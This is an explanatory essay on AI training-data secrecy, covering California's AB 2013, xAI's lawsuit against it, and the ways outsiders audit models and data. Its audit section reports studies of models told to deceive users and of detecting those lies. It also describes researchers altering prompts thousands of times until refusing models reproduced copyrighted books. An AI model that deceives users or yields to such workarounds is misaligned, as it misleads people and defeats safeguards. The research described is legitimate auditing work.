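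American law also makes investment managers reveal part of what they own. In the years researchers have studied, a manager with at least $100 million in certain US securities, mostly listed shares, had to list them on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The form shows the name and size of each holding but not the reason for it, and it leaves out bets against shares. A manager who was still buying a share could ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to keep that holding confidential until the manager disclosed it in a later amendment.

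Two studies from 2013 used these amendments to see what managers had wanted to hide. Vikas Agarwal and three colleagues found that, for up to a year, the confidential holdings performed better than those disclosed on time. Managers also took longer to build up the confidential holdings. George Aragon, Michael Hertzel and Zhen Shi found that hedge funds' confidential holdings earned unusually high returns while they were secret. The funds were more likely to ask for confidentiality on thinly traded shares, where a rival who bought first would do the most damage.

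So managers seem to know which holdings are worth hiding. But neither study shows that hiding them produced the returns. Managers would naturally ask for confidentiality on their best ideas, and those holdings might have performed nearly as well if they had been disclosed.

Shi tried to measure the damage more directly in 2017 by following hedge funds before and after they began to file Form 13F. Their performance fell, and their returns became more similar to those of other funds with the same investment style, as expected if rivals were copying them. But a fund starts filing because it has grown past the threshold, often after a run of good results. Its performance could fall even without copying, because some of the luck behind those results will run out and a larger fund has more trouble finding places to invest its money. Growth could also explain some of the similarity, since large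 funds tend to buy the same large companies.

The delay before filing Form 13F protects a firm that holds shares for a few hours, because it has sold them long before anyone reads the form, but a fund that takes nine months to build a position may reveal it halfway through. A list of training data resembles Form 13F more than a journal article, because it shows what the company chose without showing why. However, a useful website stays useful for much longer than a trading position, so a 45-day delay would protect an AI developer very little.

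### What rivals did with published data recipes

In February 2023, Meta published a paper on its first Llama model that listed seven data sources and the share of training that came from each. Common Crawl supplied 67% and GitHub 4.5%. The paper also outlined how Meta had filtered each source. In April, the company Together and several partners released RedPajama, a dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens made by following Meta's description. By June, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had used it to train a model called OpenLLaMA, which they reported performed about as well as Meta's on most of their tests.

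A few pages of description were enough for others to rebuild Llama's training data in under two months. It is less clear how much this hurt Meta. Rivals did not depend on the data table, because Meta had also published the model's design and the weights had leaked in March. Llama was also not the best model at the time.

One of the sources Meta named in the paper included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and authors who sued the company in July 2023 used the paper as evidence. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, no longer named the sources.

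Publishing the data itself helps others even more. In 2024 a large group of researchers released DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web dataset, together with the filter. The Allen Institute drew more than 90% of the pretraining data for Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from that dataset. The researchers wanted people to use their work, but a company that had paid for the same research would have given away its investment by releasing the data.

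Like IBM, Nvidia discloses a great deal and still does well. It released several trillion tokens of pretraining data for its Nemotron models in 2025, but it sells chips, so it benefits when other companies train more models. No frontier AI developer has published the full data mixture for its leading model in recent years, so nobody has observed how much a developer would lose by doing so.

### How much secret knowledge AI companies have

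If AI companies have few valuable secrets, disclosure can't harm them much. Buck and Anders, who work on AI safety at the non-profit Redwood Research, make a version of this argument in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*. Buck, who talks regularly to staff at the large developers, guesses that seeing two and a half months into the future would teach him as much that is useful for safety as joining one of them would. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

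Buck and Anders point out that models anyone can download are not far behind the leading ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. They also think companies now release models soon after finishing them, because waiting would let competitors overtake the company. An employee learns the secrets of only one company, and sometimes only some of them.

They give several counterexamples themselves. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, along with the discovery that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked so well. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These are rules for how much data to use with a model of a given size, so a developer that did not know them would have wasted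 computing power on models too large for their data.

Distillation also weakens the comparison with downloadable models. Buck and Anders acknowledge in a footnote that many of these were probably trained on the leading models' answers. The developers of these models may be further behind in methods than the test scores suggest, because a company can produce a good copy without knowing how to produce the original.

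Buck is estimating how useful the information is to a safety researcher, and a competitor wants different things. Buck and Anders think the data mixture matters little for safety, and mention it only in passing as something that even the makers of downloadable models keep secret. It could still be commercially valuable. Two and a half months may be a minor inconvenience to a researcher but most of a company's lead over its nearest rival. Buck and Anders also expect the gap to widen if one company gets well ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, because it would then be under less pressure to release its models.

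### What California requires

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of training data from anyone who offers a generative AI system to people in the state. It took effect on 1 January 2026, covers systems released since the start of 2022, and has no exemption for small companies or trade secrets. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains the twelve topics. Developers must state:

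- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points the datasets contain, which may be a range or estimate if they keep changing
- what types of data points they are
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
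- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the system used synthetic data

Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt. The law sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and its Department of Justice has asked for money to do so.

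How much developers must reveal under the law depends on what "high-level" means. A rival learns nothing if a developer may answer the first and third topics with "public websites" and "trillions". But if the developer must name each dataset and give its size, the answers would closely resemble the table in Meta's Llama paper, which others used to rebuild the data.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, contained no trade secrets. In January it asked the federal court in Los Angeles to stop California from demanding anything further while the case continued. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is the fullest public statement by any AI developer of why a description of data might be dangerous.

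xAI said that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods were all trade secrets. It gave the example of a developer training a model on legal documents. Everyone would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office. A rival that saw those names on a list could immediately collect the same material. Knowing the size of a dataset would help the rival see what it was missing, and knowing the cleaning method would show it which data xAI valued.

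xAI also described how it protects this information. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project ends. The company rehearses its response to break-ins. It listed these precautions to meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

The Justia example has a weakness, since any competent rival could think of Justia. An obscure archive that had noticeably improved a model would be a more convincing example, but xAI could hardly name one in a public document.

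### The property claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. xAI argued that AB 2013 violated this rule in two ways.

xAI's more ambitious claim was that the law is a *per se* taking, meaning that it counts as a taking whatever its benefits. Courts normally use this category when the government seizes property or lets other people onto it. xAI relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let union organisers enter farms. xAI argued that the right to keep others out is the whole point of a trade secret, so a law that ends the secrecy takes everything. Hattingh knows of no one who has won a trade secret case on this theory. He also notes that the comparison with seized land is awkward, because publication destroys a secret rather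 than transferring it to the government.

The other claim is that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking because it reduces the property's value too much. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency its test data before it could sell pesticides. Federal law let the agency publish some of that data and consult it when judging competitors' applications. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, and reached a different answer for each of three periods.

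| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data the company marked as trade secrets | Use or publication could be a taking |
| From October 1978 | Advance notice of how the agency would use and publish the data | No taking, because Monsanto accepted the terms in return for the right to sell |

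Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the agency from using the data, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. xAI argues that AB 2013 provides no way to get compensation.

xAI started work in early 2023. A legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. By then xAI had released Grok-1 and Grok-2. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in 2025, when the company knew what California would require, so its position on those models is much like Monsanto's after 1978. California can say that disclosure is simply a condition of doing business in the state. Hattingh considers that argument much weaker for the older models, because a company cannot go back and decide not to release them.

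xAI has no promise like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978, even for Grok-1 and Grok-2. Ordinary trade secret law protects a company from thieves and disloyal employees, but it doesn't guarantee that a state will never require disclosure. xAI can reply that Monsanto gave its data to the government voluntarily, while xAI had given California nothing. Its claim is therefore strongest for the two oldest models, whose data recipes are probably worth the least today.

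Courts decide whether a regulation goes so far that it amounts to a taking of property by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still use the station as before.

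The first factor is economic harm. xAI said disclosure would destroy the value of its secrets, even though it could keep using the data. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much damage.

The second consideration is what the owner reasonably expected when it invested. xAI said it had relied on a long tradition of protecting trade secrets. Hattingh answers that states have an equally long tradition of requiring disclosure, and that California already does so for cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. AI regulation had barely begun in 2023, so a developer had little reason to assume that no further rules would follow.

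The third factor is the character of the government's action, which includes its benefit to the public. xAI argued that consumers judge a model by its answers and could not use facts about its data, so the law would mainly help competitors. The company cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of amount and allowed the state to publish the lists. The court wanted more than a possible public benefit before a state could destroy valuable secrets.

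*Philip Morris* is a useful precedent for xAI, and it suggests that supporters of disclosure may hurt their case by comparing training data with food ingredients. But the Massachusetts law required companies to disclose each brand's exact ingredients, while AB 2013 requires only a summary of the data. xAI would have to show that a summary gives away as much.

### Speech and vagueness

xAI also relied on the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. How hard this makes it for a state to require disclosure depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a law that fits it closely, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, requires a substantial public interest and a law that goes no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*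 (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It lets a state require businesses to give plain, uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It compared AB 2013 with a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had found likely unconstitutional in 2024. It also argued that California was trying to influence what models say. An analysis for the state legislature mentioned biased training data, and xAI said that developers might drop certain datasets for fear that officials would disapprove.

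Finally, xAI called the law too vague to obey. AB 2013 does not define "dataset", and a summary should cover the twelve topics but isn't limited to them. xAI said it could not tell whether the state wanted 100 words or 100 pages. This argument is in tension with its property claim, since a company that doesn't know what it must reveal will struggle to prove that the law takes a particular secret. But the law is vague, and that makes disclosure riskier for a cautious company than for a careless one.

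### The March 2026 ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he agreed that xAI was entitled to sue, because it did not want to disclose more and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which it had to do to obtain an injunction.

The property claim failed because xAI did not say what its secrets were. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's view that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". PPC Land reports that xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data, and never claimed that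 its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

Renaissance Technologies had the same difficulty when Simons accused two former employees of theft but would not tell their new employer what they had taken. A court can solve this by accepting the details under seal, so if xAI has an unusual source that made its models better, it can show the judge without telling its rivals. xAI may have kept its pleading general as a tactic, or because it had nothing more specific to offer.

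xAI had no more success in a separate trade secret case against OpenAI. A judge dismissed it because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people facts they can use to choose between products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought it "strained credulity", in PPC Land's paraphrase, to say that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. He also rejected the theory about bias, noting that the phrase xAI had quoted came from a labour federation's arguments, not from a legislator. However, he saw too little evidence to decide whether the law requires more than necessary,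 and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

He found the vagueness argument less persuasive. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble, and a list of topics can give fair warning even if it is incomplete.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. In its opening brief in May, the company said he had accepted that "consumer curiosity" was not a good enough reason for the law, then refused the injunction by guessing that California might find a better one. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises the argument. California replied in July that transparency was "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It added that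 the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still had not named a secret it would have to publish.

Several groups sent the court briefs in support of California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, wrote for itself and 28 scholars and organisations. It argued that the court should apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because AB 2013 works like an ingredient label. A developer writes the summary in its own words and may add any explanation it likes. xAI had objected that it has no commercial reason to make these disclosures, and the group replied that the same is true of a tobacco company that must print health warnings. It also pointed out that xAI's lawyers had compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data was a trade secret.

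The comparison with food labels supports both sides. A label lists the ingredients but not the exact amounts or the method, so a company can label its product and still keep its recipe secret. But a label does name each ingredient, and an equally specific AI summary would name each dataset, which is the information xAI most wants to protect.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page describes another brief, in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supported a lenient test. Its support for California is notable because free-speech groups often oppose laws that compel speech. The institute argued that people need facts about these systems as citizens as well as consumers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a third brief, in which AI researchers and two AI policy organisations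 said that nobody can assess a model properly without basic information about its data, which may contain illegal material or the answers to benchmark questions.

This is true, but a high-level summary would not reveal the benchmark questions. A less detailed summary makes it easier for California to say that disclosure harms nobody, but harder to explain what good it does. xAI has the opposite problem. It said in its September reply that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources, which implies that the summaries contain useful information.

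Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because AB 2013's list of topics is open-ended. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision. Until it rules, developers still have to publish summaries. The decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary protection, though the court's reasoning could affect the rest of the case.

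The ruling could affect laws well beyond those on training data. LawAI, the legal research institute that published Hattingh's analysis, warns that confining *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, as xAI wants, would endanger other AI transparency laws in California and New York, along with financial and environmental disclosure rules. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar fears among legal experts. xAI (2026) made the same case in a March brief to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech "has no limiting principle".

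### What the posted summaries give away

The summaries that developers have posted reveal very little. OpenAI's summary covers its systems as a group and divides the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary lists similarly broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. Hattingh considers OpenAI's summary and the one Anthropic has posted a reasonable guide to what the law requires, and thinks it would be highly unusual for that much detail to count as a trade secret.

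A rival would gain nothing from any of this, because every large developer already knows that the others use public web pages, licensed data, human trainers and synthetic text. OpenAI's European summary is more informative. xAI has also published European summaries, and what it disclosed in them can no longer be secret in California.

Researchers gain almost as little from the California summaries. They cannot use them to look for poisoned websites, explain why a model writes poor Hungarian or check whether it has seen a benchmark. An illustrator can learn that a company collected images from the public web in certain years, but not whether it collected hers. Customers learn somewhat more, because they can find out whether their own conversations may become training data.

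More detailed disclosures would help both groups, though not always to the same extent.

| What the developer publishes | What a rival gains | What an outside researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories, as in the California summaries | Nothing it did not already know | Learn whether the company trains on users' conversations or synthetic data |
| Names of the main websites and datasets | Any good sources it had missed | Look for sites that are known to be compromised or that had opted out |
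| Names, shares and filtering methods, as Meta gave for Llama | Enough to build a similar dataset within months | Look for gaps in languages and subjects, and test the effect of a filter |
| The data itself, as with Olmo 3 | The finished dataset, without the cost of making it | Search for benchmark questions, books and planted documents |

Naming the main websites appears to be the best compromise between secrecy and scrutiny. Large developers crawl much of the same web, so they should learn little from a list of each other's biggest sites, while website owners and researchers would have something specific to check. The list could leave out a small, unusual source that improved a model, as well as each source's share of the data and the filters used. xAI's argument is most persuasive for those details, but none of the summaries posted so far contains them, and California has not said it will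 require them.

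## What outsiders can learn without the company's consent

Outsiders can learn about a company's models and data even if it publishes no summary and admits no inspector. Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it and study its outputs. Authors can sue the developer, and a court can order it to hand over its training data. Employees sometimes talk to journalists. The better these methods work, the less outsiders depend on what a company agrees to disclose.

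### How far testing can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor loses without access to a model's internals, and whether more queries or more computing power can make up for it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor in three tasks, and repeated each audit with different resources. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answers. At higher levels, it also received the numerical scores behind the answers, and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation.

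In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how much a model's average prediction differed between two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different sizes of this gap and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smallest probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which an outsider can already see.

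Learning about a model from its outputs assumes that the outputs are genuine. In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received one query but reported the model's answer to a different one, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. A probe with access only to predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it used, because detecting a false "yes" would have required knowing that the model's real answer was "no".

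The researchers scored this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Seeing the numerical scores raised the average AUROC from 0.50 to 0.58, and the hidden layers together added about 0.11, so the average with full access was still only about 0.69.

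The third task was to detect lies by four publicly downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

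| Transcripts available | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

So an outsider with 3,000 transcripts did almost as well as an inspector with 100 transcripts and access to one layer. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. But the results varied between models. Using only the reply text, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model.

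Each probe had been trained on the kind of lie it was tested on. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, a model under pressure to avoid harm chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, and the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Adding transcripts often lowered the scores slightly, probably because the probes had learned to detect a model following an instruction to lie. An auditor looking for a kind of lie that nobody has catalogued should expect scores closer to the lower ones.

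A high AUROC can also be misleading when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and one reply in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 replies, it would catch 90 lies and raise 990 false alarms, so only about one flagged reply in twelve would be a lie.

The fairness and manipulation experiments used tiny models with five inputs, and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor wouldn't. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources. But the results suggest that outsiders can measure a model's average behaviour fairly well on their own, and need the developer's help most when they suspect it of cheating.

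### Recovering books from a model

A model sometimes memorizes passages of its training data, so an outsider who gets it to repeat a long passage has strong evidence that the passage was in the data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, did this with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers retried the instruction with random misspellings and other changes until a version worked. They then asked the model to keep going, sometimes hundreds of times.

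The table gives the researchers' results for the first Harry Potter book. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered instructions tried first | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none | $8.16 |
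| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all of them had finished training. None could continue it, which makes it very unlikely that the models were guessing the text of the older books.

The method works only for text that a model has memorized thoroughly, and most books are memorized less thoroughly than Harry Potter. The researchers chose mainly books that they knew another model had memorized, and most attempts still recovered 10% or less. A failed attempt does not show that a book was missing from the training data, because the model may have trained on it without memorizing it, or may have memorized it and refused to repeat it. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, but produced more text when the researchers started again at each later chapter. A successful attempt does not show where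 the developer got the book, because a bought copy and a pirated one contain the same words.

Weak evidence of copying can look strong. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models given extra training on an author's books could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some books held back from that training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this measure counts any match of five consecutive words, such as "two cups on the table", whereas researchers usually require about 37. The study also generated around 100 times as much text as each book contains, so some short matches were bound to occur by chance, and it prompted the models with detailed summaries that could give away the wording.

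Cooper, who helped write the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that the longest passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, some hundreds of words long, are real evidence of memorization. The dispute matters in practice because people preparing copyright suits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence.

Researchers have tried membership inference on text that a model doesn't repeat. They test whether the model predicts a passage suspiciously well, which would suggest that the passage was in its training data. Many of these tests do little better than guessing once a developer has removed duplicates from the data, as most developers do.

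### Estimating the data mixture

Outsiders have also used a developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in its data. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on tokenizers, which companies often publish so that customers can predict the cost of a request.

A developer builds a tokenizer from a large sample of text. The software starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, and merges it into one token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, recounting the pairs before each merge. The published list of merges is therefore a ranking of what was common in the sample.

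Suppose the sample contains only English and computer code. The pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in code, while a double space occurs twice in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the double space first, it must have been at least as common as "th" in the whole sample. Writing a for the share of code, we get:

2(1 − a) + 40a ≥ 30(1 − a) + 5a

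This gives a ≥ 0.44, so at least 44% of the sample was code. Every later merge adds more such conditions. Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in samples of 112 languages, computer code and several types of English writing, then computed the proportions that came closest to satisfying all the conditions. In tests on tokenizers they had built, the estimates were very accurate for languages and less so for types of English, which share most of their vocabulary.

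Researchers estimated that code made up 63% of the sample used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. Anthropic had said very little about an early version of Claude, but the researchers estimated that its tokenizer's sample was 57.5% code and 17.4% books.

However, a developer can build its tokenizer from different data than it uses to train the model. Books made up 4.5% of the data mixture Meta published for its first Llama model, but an estimate based on the tokenizer put them at 23.1% of the tokenizer's data. Some developers also borrow a tokenizer from another company, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and its merges then reflect the other company's data. A developer can also stop publishing its tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

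Researchers have since looked for other evidence. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a method that estimates the makeup of a model's training data from the text the model generates. These estimates may help outsiders find a neglected language, but they are much too coarse to identify a particular book or website. Rivals can make them as easily as researchers can.

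### Checking which model answers

Customers who use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers, usually have to trust that the provider is running the model it advertises. The risk of getting a different model is greatest with unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by comparing their answers with the known response patterns of many models, and 11 failed the identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

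Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model suggests substitution but does not prove it. A service that passes the test may also switch models the next day.

A provider is harder to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers make this harder still, because they run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions, which also change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to tell the two apart. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

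z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the model's answers typically have a total surprise of 150 with a standard deviation of 10, an answer with 185 has a z-score of 3.5. The provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the tester corrects for the average shift before counting the answers with a z-score above 3. A provider fails if it has more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

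*API-TAIL* simulated providers that replaced 10% of their answers, using real answers from several substitute models. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, its test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. Two older tests, including the one introduced in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on. But the *API-TAIL* test also failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

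A cheating provider can try to defeat these tests by recognising the test questions and sending them to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. The *API-TAIL* test is harder to recognise because it can use ordinary questions. A more basic limitation is that the tester needs a copy of the model, and nobody outside OpenAI has one for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can only compare each leading commercial model with its own earlier behaviour.

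In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model offerings from ten providers for changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the next token. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over many requests. They found 37 probable changes, affecting 29 of the offerings. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year.

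Most providers don't reveal these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts where two answers are almost equally likely, because on those prompts even a tiny change to the model can alter which answer it gives.

Neither method can identify the cause of a change. The provider may have replaced the model, compressed it to save money, edited a hidden instruction or moved it to different chips. In early 2026, many users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained that its work had got worse, and one published an analysis of usage logs. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disputed the analysis's main conclusion but named two product changes that users had probably noticed. mcp.directory's *Why Claude felt dumber in early 2026* recounts that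 in April the company traced the complaints to three faults in the software and settings around the model, and said the model itself had not changed. Users had correctly noticed a problem, but they needed Anthropic to find the cause and had to take its word that the model was the same.

### What lawsuits have uncovered

American courts can make a company hand over evidence to the people suing it. This procedure, called discovery, has revealed far more about books in training data than any technical test.

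In his June 2025 ruling in the authors' case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup described how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, including about 200,000 from the Books3 collection, at least five million from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. After Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, authors could search a list of nearly half a million works that qualified for payment. The list became available only because of the lawsuit, and it shows which books Anthropic downloaded but not which ones it used to train a particular model.

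The writers suing Meta obtained internal messages about downloading books from Library Genesis. In one, an engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Meta asked to keep much of this material sealed. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in January 2025, writing that the request was meant "to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect sensitive information from competitors. A judge can read the documents to distinguish commercial secrets from embarrassing facts, but the public cannot when a company simply declares something confidential.

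OpenAI described two book collections only as "internet-based" in its GPT-3 paper, and legal discovery came too late to obtain them. Business Insider reported in May 2024, from unsealed court documents, that OpenAI had deleted both and that the two researchers who had assembled them no longer worked there. OpenAI said it had deleted them in 2022 because it had stopped using them.

When the data still exists, lawyers inspect it under strict conditions. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the authors' representatives examine training data in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer without an internet connection. The representatives had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave recording devices outside, and they could take notes but not copy the data into them. These conditions resemble those that supporters of confidential inspection propose for auditors, except that a judge can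 punish a company that breaks the agreement.

Inspecting data this way is slow. The New York Times and the Daily News told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data for their articles. OpenAI's engineers then erased some of the results by mistake. The company recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the newspapers could not use them to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

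Courts can also order disclosure about deployment. In the same litigation, a magistrate judge told OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, so that the newspapers could look for copied articles. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

A lawsuit gives a few people extensive access to a company's training data, but only for the purposes of the case. Lawyers look for their clients' works and have no reason to search for poisoned documents or missing languages. Most of what they find stays under seal, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes more of it public. Few authors could afford such a case alone.

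### Leaks and whistleblowers

Leaks can reveal practices that nobody has sued over. In April 2024 The New York Times, citing people with knowledge of the project, reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. A month earlier, the company's chief technology officer had told The Wall Street Journal that she was not sure whether its video model Sora had been trained on YouTube videos. In July 2024 the news site 404 Media published details from a leaked spreadsheet in which the video company Runway had listed thousands of YouTube channels as possible training material, which was more specific than anything a disclosure law had produced.

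Such a spreadsheet shows what a company considered using, but not necessarily what it used. Insiders can often explain more than a document can, because they know who made a decision and whether anyone objected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Repeated tests of the model would not have revealed that the board had been bypassed.

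The law protects some disclosures of company secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it does not protect someone who gives the same document to a newspaper. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers, but it would not protect an employee who reported the use of pirated books. Outsiders therefore can't count on a leak, and they can't infer anything about a company's behavior from the lack of one.

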